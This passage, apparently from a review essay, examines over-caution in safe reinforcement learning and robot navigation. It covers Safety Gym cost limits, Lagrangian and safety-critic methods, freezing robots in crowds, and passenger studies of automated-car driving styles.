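Many of the experiments use Safety Gym, a collection of test environments that Ray and colleagues built at OpenAI, or its successor, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), a survey, describes Safety Gym as one of the most popular public benchmarks in the field. A simulated robot drives to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box across a floor scattered with hazards. Each task's name gives the robot, the job and the difficulty, so in CarGoal2 a wheeled car drives to goals at difficulty level 2.

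*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* sets out the scoring for the simplest robot, a point that can move and turn. If ℓ_t is its distance from the goal at step t, its reward is

$$r_t = (\ell_{t-1} - \ell_t) + \mathbf{1}[\ell_t \le 0.3],$$

where the last term is 1 when the robot is within 0.3 of the goal's centre and 0 otherwise. The goal then moves to another free spot. The robot incurs a cost of 1 when it is inside a hazard zone, when it hits one of the loose vases on the floor, or when a vase it has hit moves faster than a set speed.

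The first part of the reward adds up to the distance between start and goal, whatever route the robot takes. A detour around a hazard therefore loses no reward on that trip, but it uses up steps, so the robot reaches fewer goals before the episode ends. Moderate caution in this task takes more time, but the robot loses nearly all of its reward only if it stops going to goals altogether.

The cost limit is conventionally 25 per episode, as in Tetteh and Fleming's experiments, but some papers set it lower. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, set it to 10 for the point robot. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, set it to 1 for CarGoal1, which has 9 hazards, and to 5 for CarGoal2, which has 20. Neither paper gives a reason for its limits in the main text. A robot with an average cost of 8 would count as safe under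 a limit of 25 or 10 but unsafe under a limit of 5 or 1.

### How a Lagrangian method overshoots

A Lagrangian method adjusts the multiplier λ, the penalty on cost, while the agent is learning. In the version that Bethell and colleagues use, the training program updates it after each episode:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C - d)\big).$$

C is the cost the agent has just incurred, d is the limit, and η is a small number that sets how fast λ changes.

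This rule can raise the penalty multiplier λ much faster than it can lower it. Cost can exceed the limit d by any amount but can never be less than zero, so λ falls by at most ηd per episode. If η is 0.01, the limit is 5, and an untrained robot has ten episodes with a cost of 50 each, λ rises by 4.5. If the robot then avoids every hazard, λ falls by 0.05 per episode and takes 90 episodes to return to its starting value. With a limit of 1, the return takes 490 episodes, and with a limit of zero, λ can never fall.

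Until the multiplier comes down, the agent trains under a heavier penalty than the limit requires, and it may learn to stay where it is. A common remedy, PID-Lag, uses a technique from industrial control that adds terms to the update to damp the multiplier's swings, but it does not always work. Bethell and colleagues trained a car with PID-Lag on CarButton1, where the car must press the correct button among three wrong ones and eight hazards. In ten test runs, it had a cost of zero, an average reward of 0.07 and no successes. One would expect this result from an oversized multiplier, although other faults could also produce it.

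### How a safety critic overestimates danger

The total cost of an episode doesn't show which actions were dangerous. A safety critic helps identify them by estimating the future cost of each action in a given state. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trained one to predict the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as a walking robot's fall.

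The critic learns from recorded steps. For each one, the training program moves the estimate Q_C(s, a) towards

$$c + \gamma\, Q_C(s', a'),$$

where c is 1 if the step ended in failure and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy would take there. If an action always leads straight to a fall, its estimate approaches 1. An action that always leads to that state one step earlier then gets an estimate near 0.99, if γ is 0.99. With enough data, the warning spreads back to the point where the robot could still have avoided the fall.

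The critic has little data for estimating the danger of unrecorded actions, and an underestimate could lead the robot into danger. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore train their critic to be pessimistic by raising its danger estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowering them for actions already recorded. A weight α sets how strongly training shifts the estimates.

The critic then acts as a veto. Before each step, the agent draws an action from its policy and checks that the estimated risk is at most

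$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)(d - F),$$

where F is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round of training. If the action fails the check, the agent draws again, up to 100 times. If nothing passes, it takes the least risky action it has drawn. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 0.03 and a recent failure rate of 0.01, ε is only 0.0002. If recent failures exceed the limit, ε is negative. No probability can be that low, so the agent takes the action with the lowest estimated risk, however little it helps with the task.

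Inflated cost estimates can make the agent reject safe actions. They can also leave it with no indication of how to become safer. Training changes the policy in small steps, towards actions with higher estimated reward or lower estimated cost. If the critic assigns the same high cost to every action, no small change appears to make the agent safer.

Bethell and colleagues compared critics' cost maps with the true hazards in CarGoal2. An ordinary critic underestimated the hazards at their edges, while a conservative one assigned high costs across the whole area. The error in the map's slope was 0.58 for the ordinary critic and 1.95 for the conservative one. However, the conservative critic did best on a separate measure of how well the map distinguishes hazardous from safe regions, which suggests that its map was not simply flat.

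A pessimistic agent also explores less. Mani and colleagues demonstrated this on a small grid-world island where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping into the water. They used four layouts so that the agent could not memorise a route. An agent that learned only from rewards and penalties fell in early on, then gave low values to nearly every action everywhere. It ended up moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the episode ended after 100 steps. When the researchers also gave the agent its distance from the nearest water, it explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal. Both agents had the same task and penalty, so the first agent's caution came from not knowing where the danger was.

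### Turning one setting at a time

Bharadhwaj and colleagues trained their agent with several limits on the probability of failure. The tasks included steering a point or a car around traps, pushing a block with a robot arm without toppling it, and making a four-legged robot walk without falling. In every environment, stricter limits led to fewer failures and slower growth in reward. Some failures occurred even with a limit of zero, because the critic learned to recognize failure only from examples of it.

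At a limit of 0.03, the agent's reward was similar to or higher than an unconstrained agent's, and it failed far less often. Later researchers who used the same method as a baseline got worse results. Mani and colleagues found that it kept safety violations low but performed poorly on two Safety Gym tasks. Researchers often tune their own methods more carefully than the ones they compare them with, so both the favorable and unfavorable comparisons are somewhat less reliable.

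Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, varied a penalty instead of a limit. Their agent learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to look a few steps ahead. When it predicts an unsafe state, it treats that state as permanent, with a reward of −C at every later step. They prove that, with a perfect model, the best policy never takes an unsafe action if

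$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step, and H is the largest number of steps that can pass between a disaster becoming unavoidable and happening. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 if H is 10 and about 1.73 if H is 100. Slower disasters need a heavier penalty because the agent can collect more reward before they happen.

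For a perfect planner, a penalty above this threshold adds no further safety. A real agent has an imperfect model, so a heavier penalty can still help. Thomas and colleagues tested several values of the penalty C on simulated running robots that must not fall or flip over. Larger penalties substantially reduced violations, but the robots learned to collect reward more slowly. Their proof uses the worst prediction from several learned models, but they used the average instead because it worked better in practice. The worst case was probably "overly conservative and harmed exploration".

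In both experiments, the loss was mainly slower learning. An agent that learns slowly may still reach the same final reward, and the trade-off curve describes the best policy an agent could ever have. These results therefore show that caution can lengthen training, but not how much it permanently reduces reward.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) tests SOOPER, an algorithm in which some of the caution fades as the agent learns. SOOPER starts with a cautious policy that is known to be safe. At each step, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of future cost, and switches to the cautious policy if the total reaches the limit. To make the forecast, it trains several models of the environment and adds an extra cost, weighted by λ_pessimism, wherever their predictions disagree.

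Suppose the cost limit is 25, the robot has a cost of 10 so far, and the models forecast another 6 over the remaining 40 steps, with a disagreement of 0.1 at each step. Ignoring discounting, a pessimism weight of 1 adds 4, for a total of 20, so the robot continues with its new policy. A weight of 3 adds 12, for a total of 28, so the robot switches to the cautious policy. If more data later cuts the disagreement to 0.02, a weight of 3 adds only 2.4, and the robot can keep using the new policy.

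The experiment varied this weight in a task where a cart has to swing a pole upright without leaving a marked stretch of track. With higher weights, the agent consistently met its cost limit without a significant drop in performance. Lower weights gave somewhat better performance. In a separate test on PointGoal2, the algorithm started from three policies with different degrees of caution and reached near-optimal performance from each. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres, it earned about twice the reward of its starting policy while staying within the cost limit.

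The agent's fallback behavior also matters. In another test, the researchers halved the size of the goal in PointGoal1, which made it harder to find. An agent that braked as its fallback stayed within the limit but learned more slowly than SOOPER, which kept driving carefully. The two systems also used different rules for when to intervene, so fallback behavior may not explain the whole difference.

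### Moving along the curve and moving towards it

Lowering an agent's cost limit moves it along the trade-off curve, to a point with less harm and usually less reward. A better algorithm can move an agent towards the curve, with more reward for the same harm or less harm for the same reward, but only if earlier algorithms were below the curve.

Mani and colleagues try to close this gap by helping the agent recognise danger, without changing the cost limit. They train a second network to predict how many steps away the nearest unsafe state is, using everything the agent has experienced so far. The network outputs a probability for each range of distances, and the agent receives these probabilities along with its usual observations.

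They added this network to four existing algorithms. CPO restricts each update to policies it estimates will meet the cost limit. TRPO-PID is a Lagrangian method with a damped multiplier. SauteRL adds the remaining cost budget to the agent's observations, and CRPO alternates between raising reward and reducing cost. The table gives the results on PointGoal1, where the cost limit was 10 per episode. Return is the total reward per episode at the end of training, while cost is measured over all of training.

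| Algorithm | Return without the network | Cost per 1,000 steps without it | Return with the network | Cost per 1,000 steps with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6.25 | 16.1 | 11.63 | 14.9 |
| TRPO-PID | 2.96 | 10.9 | 7.31 | 10.7 |
| SauteRL | 3.63 | 10.8 | 4.46 | 10.5 |
| CRPO | 7.49 | 15.8 | 10.49 | 15.1 |

All four algorithms earned higher returns and caused slightly less harm. TRPO-PID's return more than doubled with almost the same amount of harm, so at least 4.35 points of its original shortfall were avoidable. However, results varied a lot between training runs. The improved CRPO's return, for example, had a spread of 4.64 either side of its average.

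The method also helped in other tasks. With a simulated hand that had to turn a pen without dropping it, CPO's failures during training fell from 6,667 to 4,797, while its return rose from 4,154 to 7,176. In a driving simulator, the share of successful trips rose from 9% to 47%, and total safety cost fell by about a quarter. When the researchers gave the point robot camera images instead of distance readings, CPO's return on PointGoal1 dropped to 2.54, but with the extra network it was 8.13. Much of the performance loss that seemed to come from safety constraints was therefore due to poor information about hazards.

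Mani and colleagues varied the safety settings of their agents on the pen task and on a four-legged running task. As they gave safety more priority, failures and task performance both fell for every agent. The agents with the extra network performed better at a given level of harm, but they still had to give up reward to reduce harm further.

### Does the Uncertain Safety Critic break the trade-off?

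Bethell and colleagues make the stronger claim that their method, the Uncertain Safety Critic, is "breaking the prevailing trade-off between safety and performance". The method aims to be pessimistic only where that is justified. For each recorded action, it calculates how uncertain the critic is, and it pushes cost estimates up more strongly where uncertainty is high. It doubles the push where the predicted cost is above average. A refinement step then estimates the costs of the most uncertain examples from similar examples about which the critic is more certain.

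This produced more accurate estimates of danger. In CarGoal2, the slope error was 0.10, 83% lower than the ordinary critic's and 95% lower than the conservative critic's. According to the abstract, the method also reduces safety violations by about 40% while matching or exceeding other methods' rewards.

In a short conference version of *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026), the "nearly 40%" reduction in cost on CarButton1 is relative to DDPG, an algorithm with no safety mechanism. Average cost during training fell from 9.50 to about 6.0. The ordinary and conservative critics had slightly lower costs than the new method, at 5.96 and 5.57, but the new method earned usefully more reward, at 6.38 compared with 5.12 and 5.48. Its average cost was above the limit in four of the six tasks.

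The fuller 2025 paper also tests the trained agents. The next table, sorted by cost, gives their average results from ten test runs on CarButton1, where the cost limit was 5. RCPO, another Lagrangian method, subtracts the penalty directly from the reward.

| Method | Cost | Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID-Lag | 0 | 0.07 | 0% |
| RCPO | 0 | −0.01 | 0% |
| Ordinary safety critic | 0 | 2.63 | 50% |
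| Conservative safety critic | 7.9 | 3.96 | 70% |
| Uncertain Safety Critic | 15.9 | 6.41 | 100% |
| Uncertain Safety Critic without refinement | 22.2 | 7.65 | 100% |
| CPO | 43.7 | 6.22 | 100% |
| DDPG | 71.4 | 5.36 | 90% |

No method that met the limit succeeded in more than half of its runs. The Uncertain Safety Critic always succeeded, but its average cost was over three times the limit. Across the four safety critics, reward rose steadily with cost, as expected from a trade-off. CPO and DDPG had lower reward and higher cost than the Uncertain Safety Critic, so they clearly fell short of the best attainable trade-off.

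The table can also be used to estimate the conservative critic's avoidable loss. Like the delivery robot that varied its route, an agent can choose between two policies at random. If it used the ordinary critic's policy in half its runs and the Uncertain Safety Critic's in the other half, its average cost would be 7.95 and its average reward 4.52. The conservative critic had almost the same cost but a reward of only 3.96. A mixture with an average cost of 5 would have an average reward of about 3.8, compared with almost nothing for PID-Lag. These estimates are rough because costs varied widely between runs. For example, the Uncertain Safety Critic's average cost of 15.9 had a standard deviation of 28.4.

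The trade-off also appears within the new method. In a running task with a limit of 0.1, adding the refinement step cut the average cost during training from 0.62 to 0.20 but also cut the reward from 6.64 to 3.76. The conference version says the method has a "more favourable" trade-off than its rivals, which fits these results better than the claim to have broken the trade-off.

The trade-off curve shows the most reward any policy can earn at each limit, so no algorithm can beat it. An algorithm that outperforms all its predecessors only shows that they were further from the curve than anyone had demonstrated. In tasks this complicated, researchers don't know where the curve is, and each new result sets a minimum for the reward attainable at a given limit. An experiment can therefore prove that some of an agent's caution was wasteful, but it can't prove that none of the best agent's caution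 is.

### What the scores leave out

A simulator's designer decides in advance what counts as harm, so the simulator can count it precisely. In PointGoal, a step in a hazard zone has the same cost as hitting a vase. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that total cost doesn't distinguish rare, severe events from frequent, mild ones. A robot that clips the edge of a hazard zone 25 separate times gets the same score as one that drives into the middle and stays there for 25 steps. They propose also measuring the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps, which would distinguish these two robots.

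Designers can build severity into the cost function. In the race-car experiment, the cost of hitting an obstacle rises with the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch counts for less than a high-speed crash. This is sensible, but it is still the designer's choice. Doubling the cost of collisions without changing the limit forces the agent to be more careful, even though its surroundings are no more dangerous. Mani and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores degrees of safety and that most safe reinforcement learning has difficulty capturing what people mean by harm.

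The reward is equally artificial. It measures progress towards goals, but nobody waits for the robot, stands close enough to be frightened by it, or judges the result. The objects on the floor don't respond to the robot, whereas a pedestrian may step aside for it.

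## Robots that stop in crowds

A robot crossing a crowded room sometimes stops partway and stays there, although a person in the same position would get through. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, call this the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner (the program that picks the robot's path) classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot halts or makes needless detours. A usable path typically exists, so the planner is being too cautious. The first robots studied for this problem did not use reinforcement learning, but later ones that did also froze.

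### How predictions fill a room

To avoid a pedestrian, a planner has to predict where that person will be in a few seconds. A common starting point is to assume that people keep walking at their present velocity, with small random changes. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, writes the growth of uncertainty under this assumption as

$$\Sigma_{t+1} = A\,\Sigma_t A^{\top} + F W F^{\top}.$$

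Σ is the spread of the predicted position and velocity, A moves the prediction forward one step, and the last term adds the random changes. Without new measurements, the spread keeps growing.

Suppose a robot's planner has a woman's exact current position, but its estimate of her sideways velocity has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second. The standard deviation of her predicted sideways position five seconds ahead is then at least 1.5 metres. A robot that avoids everything within two standard deviations must treat a strip at least 6 metres wide as occupied, and a few such strips cover a room.

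Some engineers therefore kept the predicted spread small, because they expected the robot to take new measurements and replan before it got close to anyone. According to Trautman, this works if the crowd is sparse enough.

### Why perfect prediction is not enough

Suppose the planner knows the exact path of each of n people and picks the robot's path to minimise the sum of path length and collision penalties. On a floor of fixed size, each extra person leaves less free space, so the lowest achievable sum rises with n, and in a dense enough crowd no free path remains. Uncertainty about people's paths can only make this worse. Even two or three people walking shoulder to shoulder can force the robot into a long detour.

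"Perfect" prediction here means that the planner correctly predicts where people will go, but treats their paths as fixed whatever the robot does. Real pedestrians adjust to each other. In one of Trautman's recordings, people walking side by side spread out to let an oncoming pedestrian through. A planner that predicted this response could use the gap.

The planner could simply assume that everyone will give way, but Trautman warns that this would make the robot obnoxious and potentially dangerous. His method instead treats the robot as one more member of the crowd, and assigns a probability to each combination of paths:

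$$p(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n \mid z) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\psi(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n)\prod_{i} p(f_i \mid z_i).$$

Here f_R is the robot's path, the other f's are people's paths, and z is what the cameras have recorded. The product multiplies separate forecasts for the robot and each person, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The factor ψ makes near-collisions improbable. For each pair at each moment, it includes a term 1 − α exp(−d²/2h²), where d is the distance between the two and h sets the safety margin. If α is 0.99, the term is 0.01 when the two are in the same place and close to 1 when they are far apart.

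In the most probable combination of paths, several people usually change course slightly. The robot takes the first step of its own path in that combination, then recalculates. If someone keeps walking straight at the robot, the new measurements outweigh the assumption that people will cooperate, and the robot goes around them.

### A trial in a dining hall

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) reports 488 runs of this planner at lunchtime in a Caltech dining hall. The robot, which had a tablet for a face and wore a sun hat, had to travel 6 metres through diners whose only instructions were warning signs at the doors. If the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, an operator stopped it and the researchers counted the run as unsafe.

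A non-cooperative planner, which had detailed forecasts of each person but did not model how people respond to the robot, was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs. The cooperative planner with equally detailed forecasts was unsafe in 19% of 108 runs, and a cooperative planner with simpler forecasts was unsafe in 28% of 89. Modelling people's responses therefore improved safety more than making the forecasts more detailed.

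The non-cooperative planner's caution was itself dangerous. The planner found few safe paths through the crowd, so it often sent the robot along the walls, and the robot could not steer precisely enough to avoid hitting them.

However, the difference between 63% and 19% overstates the cooperative planner's benefit, because fewer of its runs took place in dense crowds. About 46% of the non-cooperative planner's runs were in crowds of roughly 0.55 people per square metre or more, compared with 19% of the cooperative planner's. Based on its failure rate at each density, about 32% of the cooperative planner's runs would have been unsafe if both planners had been tested in the non-cooperative planner's mix of densities. That is about half the non-cooperative planner's rate, rather than less than a third. Trautman, who designed the cooperative planner, also decided when to stop the robot, so the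 judgement was not blind.

A simpler "reactive" planner came closest to literal freezing. It moved the robot in a straight line and changed only its speed, choosing the highest speed that kept the risk of collision sufficiently low. It had no unsafe runs, but travel time rose more than proportionally with crowd density. Above 0.55 people per square metre, the robot could make no progress and in effect waited for the crowd to thin.

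Stopping also confused people. Trautman and colleagues note that diners could not tell whether a motionless robot was switched off or waiting for them. The cooperative robot kept rotating in place to look for an opening, which made its intention clearer.

### Poor performance at lower densities

In *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024) argue that researchers have focused too much on complete stops in very dense crowds. They cite a threefold drop in performance as density rises from 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre. They credit this figure to a 2015 journal article, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, which describes the same 488 dining-hall runs.

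Sun and colleagues do not specify which measure of performance fell. The closest match in the 2013 results is the non-cooperative planner's share of unsafe runs, which rose from 26% (5 of 19) in light crowds to 81% (17 of 21) at around 0.55 people per square metre. If this is the source, the threefold figure measures an increase in danger, not delay.

The two accounts of the trial also differ on the highest crowd density at which the cooperative planner matched human drivers steering the robot remotely. The 2013 paper gives about 1 person per square metre, and the 2015 article about 0.8. The lower figure fits the results better, since all five of the cooperative planner's runs in the densest crowds were unsafe.

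Sun and colleagues trace many of these problems to what they call pacing mismatch, in which the robot misjudges how willing a person is to make room. In their example, a robot and a pedestrian approach a door from opposite sides, and the door is wide enough for both.

If a robot sharing a doorway with a pedestrian predicts the pedestrian's path first and then plans around it, it swerves out of the way and leaves the pedestrian the whole doorway. If it plans both paths together but assumes that the pedestrian is as flexible at the door as in open space, it predicts that the pedestrian will slow down and then dash through, and it plans a similarly aggressive move. When the planner lets both parties' flexibility change as they approach, they pass through side by side. Misjudging the pedestrian's flexibility can therefore make a robot either too cautious or too aggressive. This was a simulated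 example, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs among real pedestrians.

### Steering around trouble, or asking people to move

*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) is designed to keep a robot out of places where it is likely to freeze. The program picks out pedestrians who are moving towards the robot's path, predicts their positions a short time ahead, and draws the smallest convex shape that contains those positions. If the robot is about to enter this zone, it turns away by a small angle and passes behind people where it can. In crowds denser than 1 person per square metre, a policy trained by reinforcement learning takes over.

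In a simulated corridor with 15 pedestrians, the combined system reached its goal without a collision in 60% of attempts, compared with 10% for the learned policy alone. Its successful trips were also faster, averaging 31.3 seconds against 35.4. With five people moving at random, both systems succeeded 60% of the time. In another test, a single pedestrian started 3 metres away, walked straight at the robot and stopped in front of it. The robot froze every time with three earlier methods and never with Frozone. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot eliminate freezing unless people cooperate.

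In *L2B*, Nishimura and Yonetani (2020) let a simulated robot beep to ask people to move. The robot received a reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.25 for a collision. Each beep carried a penalty of up to 0.2, depending on how close the nearest person was, which discouraged constant beeping.

With 20 pedestrians, the beeping robot succeeded in 90.6% of 500 tests, compared with 70.0% for SARL, a similar learned planner that could not beep. Collisions fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of runs, and timeouts fell from 11.6% to zero. With 15 pedestrians, however, beeping cut timeouts from 15.8% to 0.2% but raised collisions from 6.4% to 11.8%. Success still rose from 77.8% to 88.0%, but a user who cares much more about collisions than delays might prefer the silent robot.

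Beeping too often also hurt performance. When Nishimura and Yonetani lowered the penalty for beeping, the robot succeeded more often with 15 pedestrians but less often with 20, probably because people had no room to move aside.

### Crowds denser than those in training

More recent work simulates much denser crowds. L2B's 20 pedestrians started around a circle 8 metres across, an average of about 0.4 people per square metre. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, trained a robot among 11 to 16 pedestrians in a square 3 metres on each side, then tested it with up to 21, or 2.33 per square metre.

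The table shows the percentage of runs in which the robot reached its goal without touching anyone. PSS-Social is the new method. ORCA calculates a safe velocity by assuming that everyone shares the work of avoiding collisions, and the social force model treats people as exerting a repelling force on the robot. Both had exact data on every pedestrian. The other three are learned planners.

| Method | 11 people | 15 people | 17 people | 19 people | 21 people |
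|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSS-Social | 96.2 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 86.4 |
| ORCA | 95.2 | 92.8 | 87.8 | 83.6 | 74.8 |
| LSTM-RL | 91.2 | 85.8 | 83.6 | 80.8 | 74.8 |
| Social force model | 42.6 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 30.0 | 29.0 |
| DS-RNN | 43.6 | 36.2 | 28.2 | 22.0 | 12.0 |
| SARL | 47.0 | 34.0 | 28.0 | 16.6 | 9.8 |

PSS-Social reached its goal in at least 98% of runs at every density, but with 21 pedestrians it hit someone in roughly one run in eight. It was nearly stationary for less than 1% of the time, while ORCA froze more as the crowd grew. Zhang and colleagues did not use travel time as a measure, although they limited each run to 100 steps. They report a lead of more than 60 percentage points over existing learned methods. This holds for SARL and DS-RNN in the densest crowd, but the lead over LSTM-RL, which received the same information about nearby pedestrians, was 11.6 points.

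Part of the improvement came from relaxing a penalty for coming close to people. During training, the robot lost reward for each person it came close to, and in a dense crowd these losses could add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal. Zhang and colleagues therefore reduced the penalty as more people surrounded the robot. With 21 pedestrians, this raised collision-free success from 80.4% to 86.4%, though the results without the reduction varied by about 7 points between training runs.

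How the robot received information about the crowd mattered much more. The full method gives the robot data on only a fixed number of the nearest pedestrians. When Zhang and colleagues removed that cap, success was unchanged with 15 people but fell from 94.0% to 25.4% with 17, because inputs that had always been blank in training now contained data. The full method's 94.0% success rate shows that a crowd of 17 still left room to get through.

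### Where a better model of people stops helping

The dining-hall trial and the later simulations show that some robots are both slower and more dangerous than they need to be. These robots are well below the trade-off curve, and a better model of how people move can bring them closer to it without increasing harm. Simulated robots made the same kind of gain when they had better information about hazards.

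The gain disappears when people have no room to move aside. Every autonomous planner that entered the dining hall's densest crowds, above 0.8 people per square metre, consistently failed there, and human drivers also found those crowds extremely difficult. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) points out that people can also block a robot's view of the landmarks it uses to work out where it is, which can stop it however well it predicts their movements.

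Simulated pedestrians also cooperate more than real ones. In L2B's simulation, everyone within range of a beep moves away from the robot. In the dining hall, one man noticed the robot turning to find a clear path and kept stepping in front of it for fun. A planner that has learned to rely on people moving away could be dangerous near someone who has not seen the robot or cannot move quickly.

Pedestrians who step aside for a robot help keep everyone safe and lose a little time and space by doing so, but most of these experiments record only the robot's delay and its collisions. Frozone is an exception, and also reports how much room the robot left in front of people. Without such a measure, a robot that makes twenty people step aside can look more efficient than one that waits a few seconds for them to pass. Similarly, a robotaxi's journey time doesn't include the delay to other drivers when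 it holds up traffic.

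## Experiments with people in automated cars and beside robots

Simulated pedestrians can't report discomfort when a robot comes too close, so researchers have put real people in driving simulators, in charge of robot teams and next to robot arms, and asked which behaviour they preferred. In the driving simulators, passengers mostly favoured cautious driving. People who worked with robot arms were more divided, and some wanted the robot to work faster. Most of these experiments predate 2025 and had 10 to 35 participants, many of them from universities. The small samples make the average results imprecise.

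### Passengers who want a more careful driver than themselves

Engineers often assume that an automated car should copy its owner's driving. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this assumption with 15 students. In the first session, each student drove a simulated 9.6-mile route with 14 traffic situations, such as merging onto an expressway. In a later session, they rode as passengers while the car handled six of these situations, which the researchers combined into four tests.

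The car drove each test in four styles: aggressive, defensive, the student's own, and another student's. The students didn't know that one of the styles was their own. The researchers disguised it by changing the scenery and the order of the tests, and by smoothing out small swerves on the expressway.

Each driving style's defensiveness score was an average of measures such as the gap to the car ahead, the braking distance and the speed through a junction. The styles that the students rated highest as passengers were significantly more defensive than their own driving (p = 0.012). Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own in at least one test. However, the statistical test treated about 60 choices from these 15 people as independent, so the result is less certain than the p-value suggests.

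Most students thought they were choosing their own style. In each test, 80% to 93% gave their top rating to the style they believed was closest to theirs, but 46% to 67% identified their own style wrongly. The defensiveness of the style they believed was theirs correlated strongly with that of the style they preferred (0.86), but much more weakly with that of their actual style (0.40). Most of these students would probably tell a manufacturer that a car should drive as they do, but a car that copied recordings of their driving would often be too aggressive for them.

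Preferences also depended on the situation. The difference between preferred and actual style was significant in only two of the four tests. In one, a slow car ahead forced a lane change while another car approached fast in the next lane. The other involved a stop light and a left turn at a junction.

In a third test, where the car ahead slowed down and forced a lane change, the passengers on average chose a more aggressive style than their own. This is partly because several students had left more room than the "defensive" car did, so even choosing that car meant choosing less caution than they had shown at the wheel. One student, unknowingly watching a replay of their own driving, remarked that "we gave a lot of room".

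Basu and colleagues acknowledge that they found only the best of four driving styles, which may not be the one people wanted. Their simulator also did not move, so passengers could see hard braking and sharp turns but not feel them.

### Rain, trucks and bends

Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, used a simulator that moves. They recruited 42 people in Germany, but ten dropped out with motion sickness, leaving 32. The simulated car followed a five-kilometre country road with more than 30 bends and met four oncoming trucks. Each participant experienced four driving styles in both clear weather and rain.

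The researchers based three of the styles on earlier recordings of real drivers. The "passive" style used settings from the 15th percentile, at the gentle end of the range, and the "sportive" style used the 85th. The "rail" style used average acceleration limits and kept to the centre of the lane. The maximum sideways acceleration was 3.9 metres per second squared for the passive style, 4.7 for rail and 5.7 for sportive. In a bend with a radius of 50 metres, these limits allow speeds of roughly 50, 55 and 60 kilometres per hour, so the passive car was only moderately slower. It also moved aside by about 20 centimetres for an oncoming truck. The fourth style replayed the participant's own steering, which the researchers had secretly recorded.

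The table shows the average ratings after each drive.

| Driving style | Ride comfort (out of 10) | Satisfaction (out of 10) | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 8.40 | 8.34 | 3.95 |
| Rail | 7.92 | 7.94 | 3.89 |
| Participant's own steering | 7.06 | 6.96 | 3.55 |
| Sportive | 5.80 | 5.73 | 3.04 |

Passengers found the passive style significantly more comfortable than each of the other styles. They also rated it higher than the rail style for satisfaction and trust, but not significantly. As in the earlier experiment, people preferred a more cautious style to their own, and only 18% clearly recognised the replay of their own steering.

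Participants also rated how relaxed they felt at fixed points along the road. The four styles ranked in the same order in every condition, but the gaps between them changed. Rain lowered the sportive style's average from 0.50 to 0.06 and the passive style's from 1.46 to 1.19, almost level with the rail style's 1.17. The three preset styles drove the same way in dry and wet weather, so passengers seem to have wanted extra caution in the rain that the passive style did not provide. Replays of people's own steering scored slightly higher in rain (0.90 compared with 0.72), though the difference was not significant. Haselberger and colleagues suggest that people had steered more carefully on the wet road.

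Oncoming trucks made passengers significantly less relaxed with every style except the passive one, whose average barely changed, from 1.34 to 1.31. The researchers attribute this to the passive car moving aside. That manoeuvre takes almost no time, so passengers may have liked the "cautious" car partly for its response to traffic rather than its lower speed. The experiment can't separate the two, because the passive style also cornered more gently. Most participants did not consciously notice the manoeuvre, and only 15% clearly saw that the styles reacted differently to trucks.

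Haselberger and colleagues acknowledge that other experiments have had conflicting results on whether passengers prefer their own driving style. They also expect that people may accept more assertive driving as they come to trust automated cars. No participant in either simulator had an appointment to keep, so a slower ride did not make anyone late.

Passengers' ratings in this experiment were highest for the most cautious preset style, so the results can't show where extra caution would start to annoy people. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) illustrates what such a point could look like, using invented passengers instead of real ones. It scores each moment of a ride for one of them, Bob, as

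$$e = |v| - 2|a_x| - 3|a_y| - 4M,$$

where v is the car's speed, a_x its forward or backward acceleration, a_y its sideways acceleration, and M Bob's level of motion sickness. On a bend with a radius of 60 metres, the sideways acceleration at a steady speed is v²/60. If Bob does not feel sick, his score is therefore v − v²/20, which is highest at 10 metres per second. At that speed he scores the ride at 5. At 5 metres per second the score is 3.75, the same as at 15, so Bob dislikes a car that is too slow as much as one that is too fast. Another invented passenger, Alice, cares only about speed and would always want the car to go faster. The paper presents these profiles as test cases, not as models of how real passengers behave.

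### Supervisors who step in too soon

Caution can also affect people who are not on board. Someone who supervises several robots has to judge when one is about to crash. A supervisor who stops a robot that would have avoided the obstacle by itself needlessly takes attention away from the others. McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, tried to prevent such interventions by making robots turn away from obstacles before their supervisor would start to worry.

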